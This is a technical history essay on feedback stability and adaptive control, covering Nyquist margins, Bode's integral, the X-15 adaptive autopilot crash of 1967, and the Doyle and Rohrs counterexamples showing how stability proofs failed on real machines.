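The test works without a complete set of equations. Bode once calculated that the differential equation for an amplifier he had just designed was of order 55. Using Routh's table would require every coefficient of that equation, and those coefficients depend on stray effects that no circuit diagram shows. The measured curve already includes these effects, as long as they act within the measured frequency range. The curve is also more useful than the equations when a system is unstable. Erik Persson, of the Swedish electrical firm ASEA, recalled that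 around 1950 his colleagues solved their equations on mechanical calculators and did not know what to do if the system proved unstable. The Nyquist curve showed them which frequencies were causing the trouble and how to change the controller.

The theorem implies that, for some curves passing −1, the amplifier is stable at low gain, sings at a higher gain and becomes stable again at a still higher one. To test this, Peterson, Kreer and Ware (1934), in *Regeneration Theory and Experiment*, built such an amplifier, opened its loop and measured it from 500 to 1.2 million cycles a second. They then closed the loop and changed the gain in steps. The amplifier sang in the two ranges of gain predicted from the curve and was quiet in the other two. The predicted and observed limits agreed within one decibel, or about 12 percent in voltage. Black's suspected rule would have wrongly classed one of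 the quiet ranges as unstable.

### How close to the edge

An engineer can also see on Nyquist's plot how near the curve comes to −1. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the curve reached that point. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that would bring the curve to −1, measured at the frequency where the loop returns a tone at its original amplitude.

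The loop L(s) = k/(s + 1)³ could describe three identical stages that each respond a little late. At frequency ω, each stage divides the amplitude of a tone by √(1 + ω²) and delays it by an angle whose tangent is ω. At ω = √3, each stage halves the tone and delays it by 60 degrees, so the loop returns k/8 of the tone with a total lag of 180 degrees. At k = 8, the curve passes through −1 and instability begins. At k = 4, it crosses the real axis at −0.5, which leaves a gain margin of 2.

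At k = 4, the loop returns a tone at its original size when (1 + ω²)^(3/2) = 4, or ω ≈ 1.23. At that frequency each stage lags by about 51 degrees and the three together by 153, which leaves a phase margin of 180 − 153 = 27 degrees. The loop can therefore tolerate an unmodelled delay of up to about 0.38 time units.

| k | Gain margin | Phase margin | Share of a steady disturbance that remains | Effect on a disturbance at ω = √3 |
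|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 68° | 33% | 1.3 times larger |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 20% | 2 times larger |
| 6 | 1.33 | 10° | 14% | 4 times larger |

Each margin holds only if nothing else changes. At k = 4 the loop stays stable with a 50 percent rise in gain or a delay of 0.2, but not with both, because at k = 6 it can tolerate a delay of only 0.12.

### Bode's integral

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. As k rises, the loop suppresses steady disturbances better and amplifies those near ω = √3 more. Bode proved that this is unavoidable. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. If the opened loop is stable and its response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

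∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so the two areas must be equal. If the loop is unstable when opened, the right-hand side is π times the sum of its growth rates, and the positive area exceeds the negative area by that amount.

Spacecraft designers still face this problem. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, describe a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the craft. Raising the controller's bandwidth (the range of frequencies it acts on) by a quarter kept the stability margins at levels they considered reasonable, but raised the worst amplification of disturbances from 1.92 to 2.43. They conclude that a satellite may point most accurately when the bandwidth is well below the maximum that the usual margins allow.

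Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, argued in his December 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* that designers cannot hide the harm by spreading it thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Spreading the harm that thinly would require the loop to follow its design precisely over a huge range of frequencies, and real hardware stops doing so above some limit, which he calls the available bandwidth.

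His main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds, a small pitching motion without control would grow as e^(6t), doubling about every eighth of a second. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, or six cycles a second, because the fuselage began to bend at that frequency and the flight computers could not handle much faster signals. Suppose the designers want disturbances suppressed below 3 radians per second and spread the harm evenly up to 40. If M is the resulting amplification, Bode's integral becomes

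40·ln M − 3 = 6π,

which gives M ≈ 1.73, close to Stein's figure of 1.75. He found that the best phase margin for a loop of this shape was 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45. Several design teams had looked for an acceptable controller with modern software, which hid the limit from them, and had discovered the problem only late in the project. The X-29 flew under a special exemption, with margins that engineers measured in flight, and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

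### The Gripen

The margins describe small motions. A control surface can move only so far and so fast, and Stein stresses that an unstable system with limited control is stable only near its target. If a deviation x grows at a rate 6x and the controls can push back at a rate of at most U, no command can recover the aircraft once x exceeds U/6. This holds for every controller, linear or not, so a learned controller would face the same limit. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with limits on how fast the surfaces could move, and it worked for small commands. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

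On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. The pilot survived with minor injuries. Investigators had not reached a final conclusion when Stein gave his lecture, but press reports suggested that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. Stein confirmed in his 2003 notes that the cause was an unstable oscillation with saturated actuators. Saab's engineers redesigned and retested the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. They then redesigned the control laws again, this time successfully.

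Stein blamed the culture of his field as well as the physics. He thought the field had come to value mathematical rigour for its own sake, and that its formal tools obscured the limits that Bode's integral makes clear.

### When a finite test is enough

By the 3/n rule, a few hundred failure-free runs only put an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail. A Nyquist curve drawn from the same number of tones supports a much stronger claim, that every small disturbance will die out, including ones nobody tried. This claim rests on Nyquist's theorem, which applies to loops that are linear and do not change over time. A linear loop's response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each, and any disturbance is a sum of tones, so testing the tones is enough. A language model's answers to two prompts don't determine its answer to both at once, so a tester cannot work out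 its answers to untried prompts by combining its answers to tried ones.

Peterson and colleagues found that when heavy load made their amplifier less linear, the gain at which it began to sing, or oscillate, moved further from the prediction. They also warned that the test covers only the loop that the engineer opened. For example, in a push-pull amplifier, which uses a pair of tubes, one path can be stable while another oscillates.

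The measurements must also cover all the frequencies that matter. Nyquist gives the example of a circuit whose response, in theory, levels off at high frequencies instead of falling to zero. Its theoretical curve does not enclose the critical point, so the circuit looks stable. Any real version has a little stray capacitance, which brings the response down to zero at still higher frequencies. As the response falls, the curve goes around the critical point, so the real circuit is unstable. A tester who stopped at too low a frequency would miss this, and could also miss a narrow resonance between two test tones.

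The requirement that the loop not change over time is hard to meet in aircraft, because their response to the controls varies with speed and altitude. Engineers therefore need a separate curve for each flight condition, and even a full set does not prove that the aircraft will be stable while it moves quickly between conditions or while the controller adjusts its own gain.

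## The adaptive autopilot of the X-15

The X-15 rocket plane flew through a wider range of conditions than almost any other aircraft. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. In about twelve minutes, it could climb above 350,000 feet, where its tail had almost no air to push against, and return through dense air at several times the speed of sound. An autopilot gain high enough to steady the aircraft in thin air could make it unstable at lower altitudes.

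The conventional remedy is to measure speed and air pressure and look up a suitable gain. In 1956 the US Air Force began to study an alternative called adaptive control, in which the autopilot monitors its own control loop and adjusts the gain during flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that trials on two fighters, the F-94 and the F-101, had convinced the government by 1958 that the idea was practical, although neither aircraft could fly fast or high enough to test it fully. Honeywell built the X-15's version, the MH-96, and the last of the three X-15s first flew with it on 20 December 1961.

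Routh's test was then 84 years old and Nyquist's 29, but both apply to a loop whose gain stays fixed. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, calls this period the "brave era" and summarizes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" He notes that several adaptive schemes appeared without any supporting analysis.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation. A circuit computed how an ideal aircraft would respond to this command. The ideal aircraft would reach 63 percent of the commanded rate within half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 compared the ideal rate with the actual one, multiplied the difference by its gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the ideal more closely.

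The MH-96 found the highest usable gain by raising the gain until the loop began to oscillate, then backing off. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes the gain changer that did this. A filter passed only oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would first become unstable, and a rectifier turned them into a steady voltage proportional to their size. A motor turned the gain down when this voltage exceeded a fixed reference and up when it fell below. The designers wanted the MH-96 to stay close to the critical gain, at which the loop just begins to oscillate, throughout the flight.

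The loop L(s) = k/(s + 1)³, which becomes unstable at k = 8, shows why this was attractive. Let k be the controller's gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the tail, and suppose that the effectiveness rises from 1 to 5 as the aircraft descends. (These numbers are illustrative, not the X-15's own.)

| Controller | Thin air, effectiveness 1 | Denser air, effectiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain of 1.2 | k = 1.2; 45% of a steady disturbance remains | k = 6; 14% remains |
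| Adaptive gain, working as intended | gain 7.8, k = 7.8; 11% remains | gain 1.56, k = 7.8; 11% remains |
| Adaptive gain, stuck at 7.8 | k = 7.8; 11% remains | k = 39; unstable |

The adaptive controller performs equally well in both conditions without requiring advance measurement of the tail's effectiveness, but this leaves almost no stability margin. At k = 7.8, a 3 percent rise in gain makes the loop unstable, and the loop amplifies disturbances near its critical frequency by a factor of 40. The MH-96's designers placed that frequency above the aircraft's natural pitching frequency and below the structure's lowest vibration frequency.

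The gain changer was itself a feedback loop, with the first loop as its plant. It measured an oscillation in that loop and changed the loop's gain in response. Nobody had proved that it would reach a safe gain and stay there.

The scheme was less reckless than it sounds. Åström notes that a related design, in which a relay keeps a small oscillation going, automatically has a gain margin of 2. A relay's output is always +1 or −1. If its input is an oscillation of size A plus a much smaller steady signal B, the output contains an oscillation of size 4/π and has an average of 2B/(πA). The relay therefore multiplies the oscillation by 4/(πA) and the steady signal by half as much, so slow commands pass through at half the critical gain. This works only while B is small. Once B exceeds A, the relay stays on one side and the oscillation disappears from its output.

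### Sixty-five flights

The first trouble came on the ground, when engineers connected the MH-96 to a full-size working model of the X-15's controls and it shook the pilot's stick. The X-15's linkages had much more slack than the F-101's, so small movements of the servos did not reach the tail. Without an oscillation to measure, the gain changer let the gain drift above its critical value, and the shaking began when some disturbance took up the slack. The engineers slowed the servos to match the tail surfaces, which could move at no more than 26 degrees a second, and made the gain fall faster. They also needed a filter to stop the tail from resonating, but its lag caused new oscillations. Much as governor builders had done a century earlier, they kept adjusting the system until they reached an acceptable compromise, which required lowering the whole range of gains.

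The system did well in flight. After seven acceptance flights, nine pilots flew it another 58 times, reaching 354,200 feet. Technicians once coated one side of the horizontal tail with an experimental heat-resistant material that made it an inch thicker than the other side, with no effect on the aircraft's handling. In a simulator, pilots with the MH-96 could fly versions of the X-15 that nobody could control without it.

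NASA also compared pilots' ratings of the MH-96 and the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s. The ratings differed little for most of the flight. Damping was uneven in the fixed-gain aircraft, but even at its lowest typical level, each swing was only about 14 percent as large as the one before, and pilots felt the motion stop at once. The MH-96 was clearly better above the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its higher gain removed oscillations before the air thickened.

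The gain was often far from the value the designers intended. Thompson and Welsh call this "the rule rather than the exception". Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contained some oscillation at the filter's frequency, so they drove the gain down. During descents, the gain often stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened, which put it above the critical value. Pilots usually did not notice either deviation.

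NASA called the system's reliability excellent. Only two lasting failures affected its performance in 65 flights, and the pilot noticed one of them. A reliability model predicted an average of 200 hours between failures, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain system. But 65 flights of about twelve minutes come to 13 hours of free flight, far too little to confirm that prediction. These figures also cover only component failures, and the most serious problem with the MH-96 could occur when every component was working.

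### How a large command hid the oscillation

Suppose the electronics can pass signals of up to 10 units, and the gain changer is measuring an oscillation of 1 unit. If the pilot's command adds a steady 12 units, the combined signal swings between 11 and 13, and the output saturates, staying at 10. The filter now receives no oscillation, so the gain changer raises the gain, even if the loop is already close to instability. Once the gain passes its critical value, the oscillation grows until the tail surfaces are moving as fast as they can, and it then sustains itself.

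Pilots could easily give commands this large. The engineers had added the MH-96 to an existing mechanical control system, so the stick still moved the surfaces through the old linkage, and the electronic limits did not restrict the pilot's commands.

The layout of the X-15's tail made saturation more dangerous. The same two horizontal surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. If an oscillation in pitch keeps both surfaces moving at full speed, they have no speed left to control roll.

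NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. On the flight it describes in detail, the pilot had made only a "rather modest" pitch command, together with some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for the conditions, so even a small command could saturate the electronics.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight, with a planned peak of 250,000 feet. The aircraft carried several experiments, including a motor-driven probe that moved back and forth in a pod on the right wingtip. The probe had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, fault the programme's managers for not requiring tests of such equipment under flight conditions.

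One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, and for nearly three minutes the electrical noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gain below the critical value. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the MH-96 also used its gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft above the atmosphere, since a high gain normally meant thin air. The rockets switched on when the average gain reached its 90 percent level and switched off when it fell to 60 percent. Thompson and Welsh found that the rockets were off almost the whole time the aircraft was coasting above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

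Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the aircraft's heading started to drift to the right. The pitch and roll servos cut out, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds. Shortly after the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, he switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument was in a special mode for a precision task, and Barshi and colleagues think he read it as if it were in normal mode. His corrections turned the aircraft further off course. The control room had no display of heading, and the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". By 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

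During the spin, a circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope responded to the fast rotation by switching off the yaw damper. The rotation and Adams's large commands also masked the oscillation that normally held the gains down, so the gains rose to their maximum. Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in a steep inverted dive.

The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Adams no longer had effective control or damping in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies it as the only accident to have killed crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight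 control system.

Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that investigators named vertigo, which Adams had experienced before, as a contributing factor because it seemed the only explanation for why he didn't notice the drift. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation. They found no sign that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. He may still have had vertigo later, when he was steering the wrong way, but a misread instrument could also explain that error.

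### A redesign with a stability proof

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident in 2008 and tried a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96. They modeled the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they reduced the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80 percent. The aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, and fell into a rapidly rolling dive in which the MH-96's gain system oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

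The new controller combined a conventional part, designed at ten points along the planned path, with an adaptive part that adjusted many gains at once and allowed for limits on how far the surfaces could move. With the same failure, it completed the flight, even though the damage reduced the surface's effective travel from 30 degrees to 6. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such controllers all 200 X-15 flights, "without a single exception, would have been performed safely". They described the MH-96's lack of a stability proof as a deficiency that the crash had exposed and later theory had corrected.

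In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) present the work more cautiously, as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios. The article won an award from the IEEE Control Systems Society.

The conclusion about all 200 flights goes well beyond the evidence. The 2008 simulations covered one planned path and one failure, while most X-15 flights used the two aircraft that never had an MH-96. The simulated failure, a lasting 80 percent loss on one surface, also differed from the one on Adams's flight. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded flight data were not available, so they worked from the radio transcript. But Thompson and Welsh had published recorded traces of the aircraft's attitude, tail movement and pitch gain, which showed interference with the gain changer instead. The simulated aircraft had no steering rockets, so the simulations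 could not reproduce their shutdown. The redesign allowed for limits on how far the surfaces could move, but in Adams's dive the surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move.

Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that the system's motion stays bounded if the commands change slowly enough. A pilot fighting a spin may change commands faster than that, and an aircraft can break up even while its motion is bounded. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, acknowledged that theoretically sound methods for verifying adaptive controllers were "conspicuously absent", and tried to supply some in his thesis. The redesigned controller never flew on an X-15, so the evidence for it is a conditional theorem and a successful simulation.

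### How much a proof could have prevented

Even with a proof about the pitch loop, the probe would still have arced, Adams would still have misread his instrument and the controllers would still not have seen his heading. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, describe electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues think that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillation that the MH-96 produced.

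Thompson and Welsh reached a similar conclusion in 1970. They did not blame the crash solely on the adaptive concept, and pointed out that faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final problem. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises. The system "functioned as designed", but the designers had not considered this combination of events.

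The missing analysis matters most for the last seventeen seconds. A proof that the gain changer would keep the loop stable would have had to assume that the oscillation always reached the filter and that the tail surfaces could keep up with their commands. Engineers had known since early in the development that the surfaces could not keep up with large commands. Attempting the proof might therefore have been more useful than the finished theorem, because it would have put this known weakness at the top of the list of conditions.

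### What the earlier flights had shown

Before Adams's last flight, the MH-96 had flown 64 times without the loss of the aircraft. By the 3/n rule, this puts a 95 percent upper bound of about 4.7 percent on the chance of a loss per flight, and a loss on the 65th flight is consistent with that bound. But the probe had not been operated at high altitude on any of the earlier flights, so for that condition n was zero and the rule gives no bound.

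The two losses of roll control were more informative than the dozens of uneventful flights, though a count of crashes alone would have recorded both flights as successes. NASA does not date them but describes them separately from the crash. If both happened before the crash, the rate of such incidents was 2 in 64, or about 3 percent, with a 95 percent upper bound of 9.5 percent. At 3 percent, the chance of at least one more in the next twenty flights is nearly even.

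The incidents should have led engineers to treat the gain changer as unsafe during saturation. In the detailed record, the pitch gain was far above its critical value and the tail surfaces had no capacity left for roll, the same combination that followed Adams's spin. A modest command could be enough to produce this combination. If the specification had required that the gain never stay above its critical value, and not only that the aircraft return, the engineers would have counted these flights as failures, along with many descents that the pilots thought were normal.

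The minimum gain gave acceptable handling and was below the critical value at all but the highest air pressures. The pilot could reduce the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was too high. Engineers could easily have added a warning light, or made the system drop to minimum gain whenever the tail surfaces kept moving at full speed for more than a moment, and tested either change on the ground simulator.

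## Stability proofs that failed on real machines

Nobody had proved that the X-15's adaptive autopilot would keep its loop stable. By 1980 theorists had stability proofs for a new generation of adaptive controllers, and for the "optimal" regulators that aerospace engineers had developed over the same years. The theorems were correct, but they applied to plants slightly simpler than real ones, and two counterexamples showed that the difference could make a loop unstable.

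### Doyle's example

To design an optimal regulator, an engineer writes down the plant's equations, sets one penalty for errors and another for control effort, and computes the feedback gains that minimize the total penalty. If the equations are linear and the penalties quadratic, engineers call the result a linear-quadratic regulator. It requires measuring every state of the plant, meaning every quantity that determines how the plant will move next. With those measurements and a single control input, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if its gain falls by up to half or rises by any amount, and to have a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

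Few machines have a sensor for every state. Designers usually estimate the states with a Kalman filter, which simulates the plant as it runs, predicts each measurement and corrects its estimates in proportion to the prediction error. If the noise is as the designer assumed, the regulator and filter together are again optimal. By 1975, though, design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine had exposed weaknesses in such designs. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no guaranteed margin remains once the filter is added.

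His example has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w.

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes to be 1. The only sensor measures x₁, with some noise. The optimal command is u = −f·(x₁ + x₂), using estimates of the two states, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times its prediction error. The two gains are

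f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the penalty on errors relative to effort, and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise.

Suppose first that the controller can measure both states. If we look for disturbances of the form e^(nt), as Maxwell did, we get n² + (mf − 2)·n + 1 = 0, so the loop is stable exactly when m is greater than 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, the loop stays stable even if the actuator loses half its strength or gains any amount.

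With the filter in the loop, the equation is fourth-degree and its constant term is 1 + (1 − m)·d·f. If that term is negative, the equation has a positive real root and the loop runs away. The actuator's strength, m, must therefore stay below 1 + 1/(df). Routh's test gives the lower limit.

| q and σ | f and d | Both states measured: m may fall by | With a filter: m may fall by | With a filter: m may rise by |
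|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 8.5% | 4% |
| 60 | 10 | 80% | 7% | 1% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 98% | 1% | 0.01% |

The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the state from the commands, assuming that m = 1. If the actuator is 2 percent too strong, every command makes the prediction wrong, and the filter corrects for the error as if the disturbance had caused it. High gains f and d then magnify the error. Designers of the time often lowered the penalty on effort, or assumed a stronger disturbance, because they believed this made a loop less sensitive. Doyle pointed out that in his example both changes make the loop more fragile.

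Anyone who simulated these regulators on the designer's own equations would have found them all stable, because in those equations m is exactly 1.

Controllers of this family are now common in industry under the name of model predictive control, and engineers seldom mention the problem. The stability proofs don't explain why, because most of them assume perfect measurement of every state. Part of the reason may be that Doyle's disturbance is unusual, since it strikes both states at once and with equal force. But even if the disturbance enters through the second equation alone, with q and σ both at 1, the actuator's strength can rise by only 8 percent before the system becomes unstable. If the designer instead tunes the filter for a disturbance a million times stronger, the strength can rise sixfold or fall by nearly half. Doyle had suggested something similar at the end of his paper, adding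 fictitious noise to the filter's design. This makes the controller robust, but the designer is then knowingly using a false premise in the optimality theorem.

### What the adaptive proofs assumed

The regulator in that example has fixed gains, but an adaptive controller might solve the problem by learning the actuator's real strength. Between 1978 and 1980, Narendra and Valavani; Feuer and Morse; Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines; and others proved that several such controllers were stable from any starting point.

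The simplest case takes a few lines. Let the plant be dy/dt = −y + 2u. The designer knows that the equation is of the first degree and that a positive command pushes the output up, but does not know the numbers. The output y should imitate a reference model, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the operator's command. The controller applies u = a·r − b·y. With a = 1.5 and b = 1 the plant would match the model exactly, but since the controller doesn't know this, it starts elsewhere and adjusts both gains according to the error e = y − y_m:

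da/dt = −e·r and db/dt = e·y.

Now take the Lyapunov function V = ½e² + (a − 1.5)² + (b − 1)². Differentiating it and substituting the equations above, everything cancels except

dV/dt = −3e².

So V never rises, which means the error and both gains stay bounded. For any bounded command, the error also converges to zero. The adjustment rule does not use the values of the plant's parameters.

The general theorems cover plants of higher degree, but they assume that there are no disturbances and that the designer knows an upper limit on the degree and exactly how far the plant lags behind very fast signals. In a 1985 paper, Åström observed that the standard assumptions were strong enough for a fixed controller with high gain to do the same job. Every fixed b above −0.5 makes the first-order plant stable, for instance, so the designer could have chosen a large b and left it alone.

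### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs attacked the assumptions in his doctoral thesis at MIT. One of his co-authors, Lena Valavani, had helped to produce one of the proofs, and another was Gunter Stein. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, applied the controller above to the plant

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

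The first factor is the plant in the proof, and the second represents unmodelled dynamics, which here are fast and heavily damped. The second factor passes slow signals almost unchanged, about an eighth of a second late. However, it makes the plant lag by 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, while a first-order plant never lags by more than 90 degrees. It also puts an upper limit on b, because Routh's test shows that the loop is unstable once b exceeds 17.

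The simulations started from gains at which the loop was stable, a = 1.14 and b = 0.65, and covered several combinations of command and disturbance.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable in about a minute |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable in about nine minutes |
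| 0 | 3, constant | unstable in under twenty minutes |

The failures at 16.1 radians per second come from the plant's lag. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by a signal and adds up the product over time, and the controller then multiplies the total by the same signal. If the error and the signal contain the same sine wave, this acts as a gain that keeps growing while the wave lasts. If the plant lags by less than 90 degrees, even a very large gain of this kind only shrinks the error. But at 16.1 radians per second the lag is 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of the correction and makes the error grow.

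The nine-minute failure is slower and harder to see. Suppose the command is constant and the disturbance leaves a ripple of size ε in the measured output. The same ripple appears in the error, so the product e·y contains ε²·sin², which is never negative, averages ε²/2 and pushes b upwards. Raising b alone would pull the output below its target, and the resulting error drives a upwards too. The gains climb together, each at about ε²/4 per second, while the output stays where it should be. No value of b is too large for the plant in the proof, but on the real plant b eventually reaches 17, which is too large. Adding up the drift in b from 0.65 to 17 for the disturbance 0.5 sin 8t gives a little under ten minutes, close to the simulated time.

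Rohrs and colleagues stressed that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and that the time to failure grows with the square of the reduction. With a ripple a tenth as large, the nine minutes become about fifteen hours. A tester could then run the controller for an hour, reset it, and repeat this a hundred times without a failure. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 3 percent of one-hour runs should fail. That is correct, since none would, but the controller would still fail every time it was left on for a day.

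In an earlier version of the work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths and concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. Those disturbances are hard to reconcile with the 1985 paper, whose timing rule implies that drift from such a small ripple would take many thousands of years. The 1985 paper used disturbances between 0.1 and 3 and reached a milder conclusion, accepting adaptive control where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could take over.

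Both versions relied on mathematical analysis and simulation, and neither reported a failed machine. Rohrs and colleagues themselves wanted to know how the adaptive systems already in service differed from the ones in the theorems.

### Replies and repairs

Åström (1983), in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control*, worked through the simulations, and the journal printed a commentary by him after the 1985 paper. He accepted the results and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment", but disputed the diagnosis. He argued that with a constant command, the data can determine only one number, while the controller adjusts two gains. In the example, any gains a and b with a = b + 0.5 give the right steady output, so the data don't prevent the gains from drifting along that line. His remedy, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data", was a command that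 varies enough to determine both gains, slowly enough not to excite the fast dynamics, and with enough energy to outweigh the noise. If the command doesn't vary, the controller should add its own test signal or stop adapting.

However, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) showed that the gains can drift even when the signals vary enough to determine them and adaptation is arbitrarily slow, if too much of the signals' energy lies at frequencies where the relevant lag exceeds 90 degrees. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that exciting signals were not a complete solution. Rohrs and his respondent Åström addressed the problem together, with Stein, in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

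In a later example by Åström, from 1989, the adjustment rule with the stronger stability proof performed worse when the model was inexact. The controller adjusts a single number, a multiplier on the command, whose correct value is 1. The older of two adjustment rules, from the 1950s, multiplies the error by the reference model's output. The newer one, which came out of the stability proofs, multiplies it by the command. If the model is exact, the newer rule is stable however fast it adapts, while the older one can become unstable. Åström then added a lag of a sixteenth of a second that the model omitted. For a command of sin 3.9t, the multiplier settled at 1.06 under the older rule and 21.5 under the newer one. At 4.1 radians per second, just past the point where the plant lags by 90 degrees, it settled at 1.07 under the older rule, and the newer rule was unstable.

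During the 1980s theorists changed the adjustment rules so they could prove results about imperfect plants. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough for the disturbance alone to explain. Leakage pulls each gain back towards a chosen value. Projection stops a gain at a preset limit, and a limit of 10 on b would have halted the drift well short of 17. The new theorems generally guaranteed that errors would stay bounded, not that they would vanish. They also required numbers that the original proofs had not, such as the size of the largest disturbance or the range of safe gains, which the designer had to get from knowledge of the plant.

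The repairs were still under way in 2011, when *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. The paper offered a solution, based on projection, for linear plants that don't change over time and whose states the controller can all measure. The optimal regulator's guarantee had also required measuring every state.

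Meanwhile, Åström estimated in 1989 that more than 100,000 industrial loops used adaptation or automatic tuning, including those in over 4,000 dialysis machines from one Swedish firm. Many of the products kept a simple conventional controller and adjusted it by methods that theorists had not studied. He observed that users often needed only automatic tuning, in which the controller runs a short experiment when an operator asks for it and then holds its gains fixed, so they cannot drift. This use shows that adaptive methods could be useful, but not that the proofs had made them safe, since the products mostly avoided the conditions in which the proofs mattered.

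### How much a proof is worth

Bernstein, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, wrote in December 1999 that the gap between control theory and practice was large, though his evidence for its size was only anecdotal. He blamed much of it on models. A 20 percent error in the strength of a beam does not grow, so a 50 percent margin covers it. In a feedback loop, a small error can have an arbitrarily large effect, so no detail of the hardware is too minor to matter. In robust control, a branch of theory that developed partly in response to Doyle, the engineer designs one fixed controller for a range of possible plants. Bernstein objected that the engineer must still state that range in advance, while bolts loosen and lubricant dries out in ways that nobody specified. He wanted theory that depended less on models and controllers that learned more from the running machine. This is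 close to the adaptive programme that Rohrs had criticised, and Bernstein did not show how such learning would avoid the drift.

Ben Recht had asked for more rigour in machine learning in 2017, but in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) he was sceptical about what rigour had achieved in control. He contrasted AI researchers, who build first and patch later, with control theorists, who want the mathematics before anyone builds, and found neither approach satisfactory. Citing Doyle, he called the optimal regulator's margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion". He argued that real robustness comes from "engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", through years of simulation and pilot programmes.

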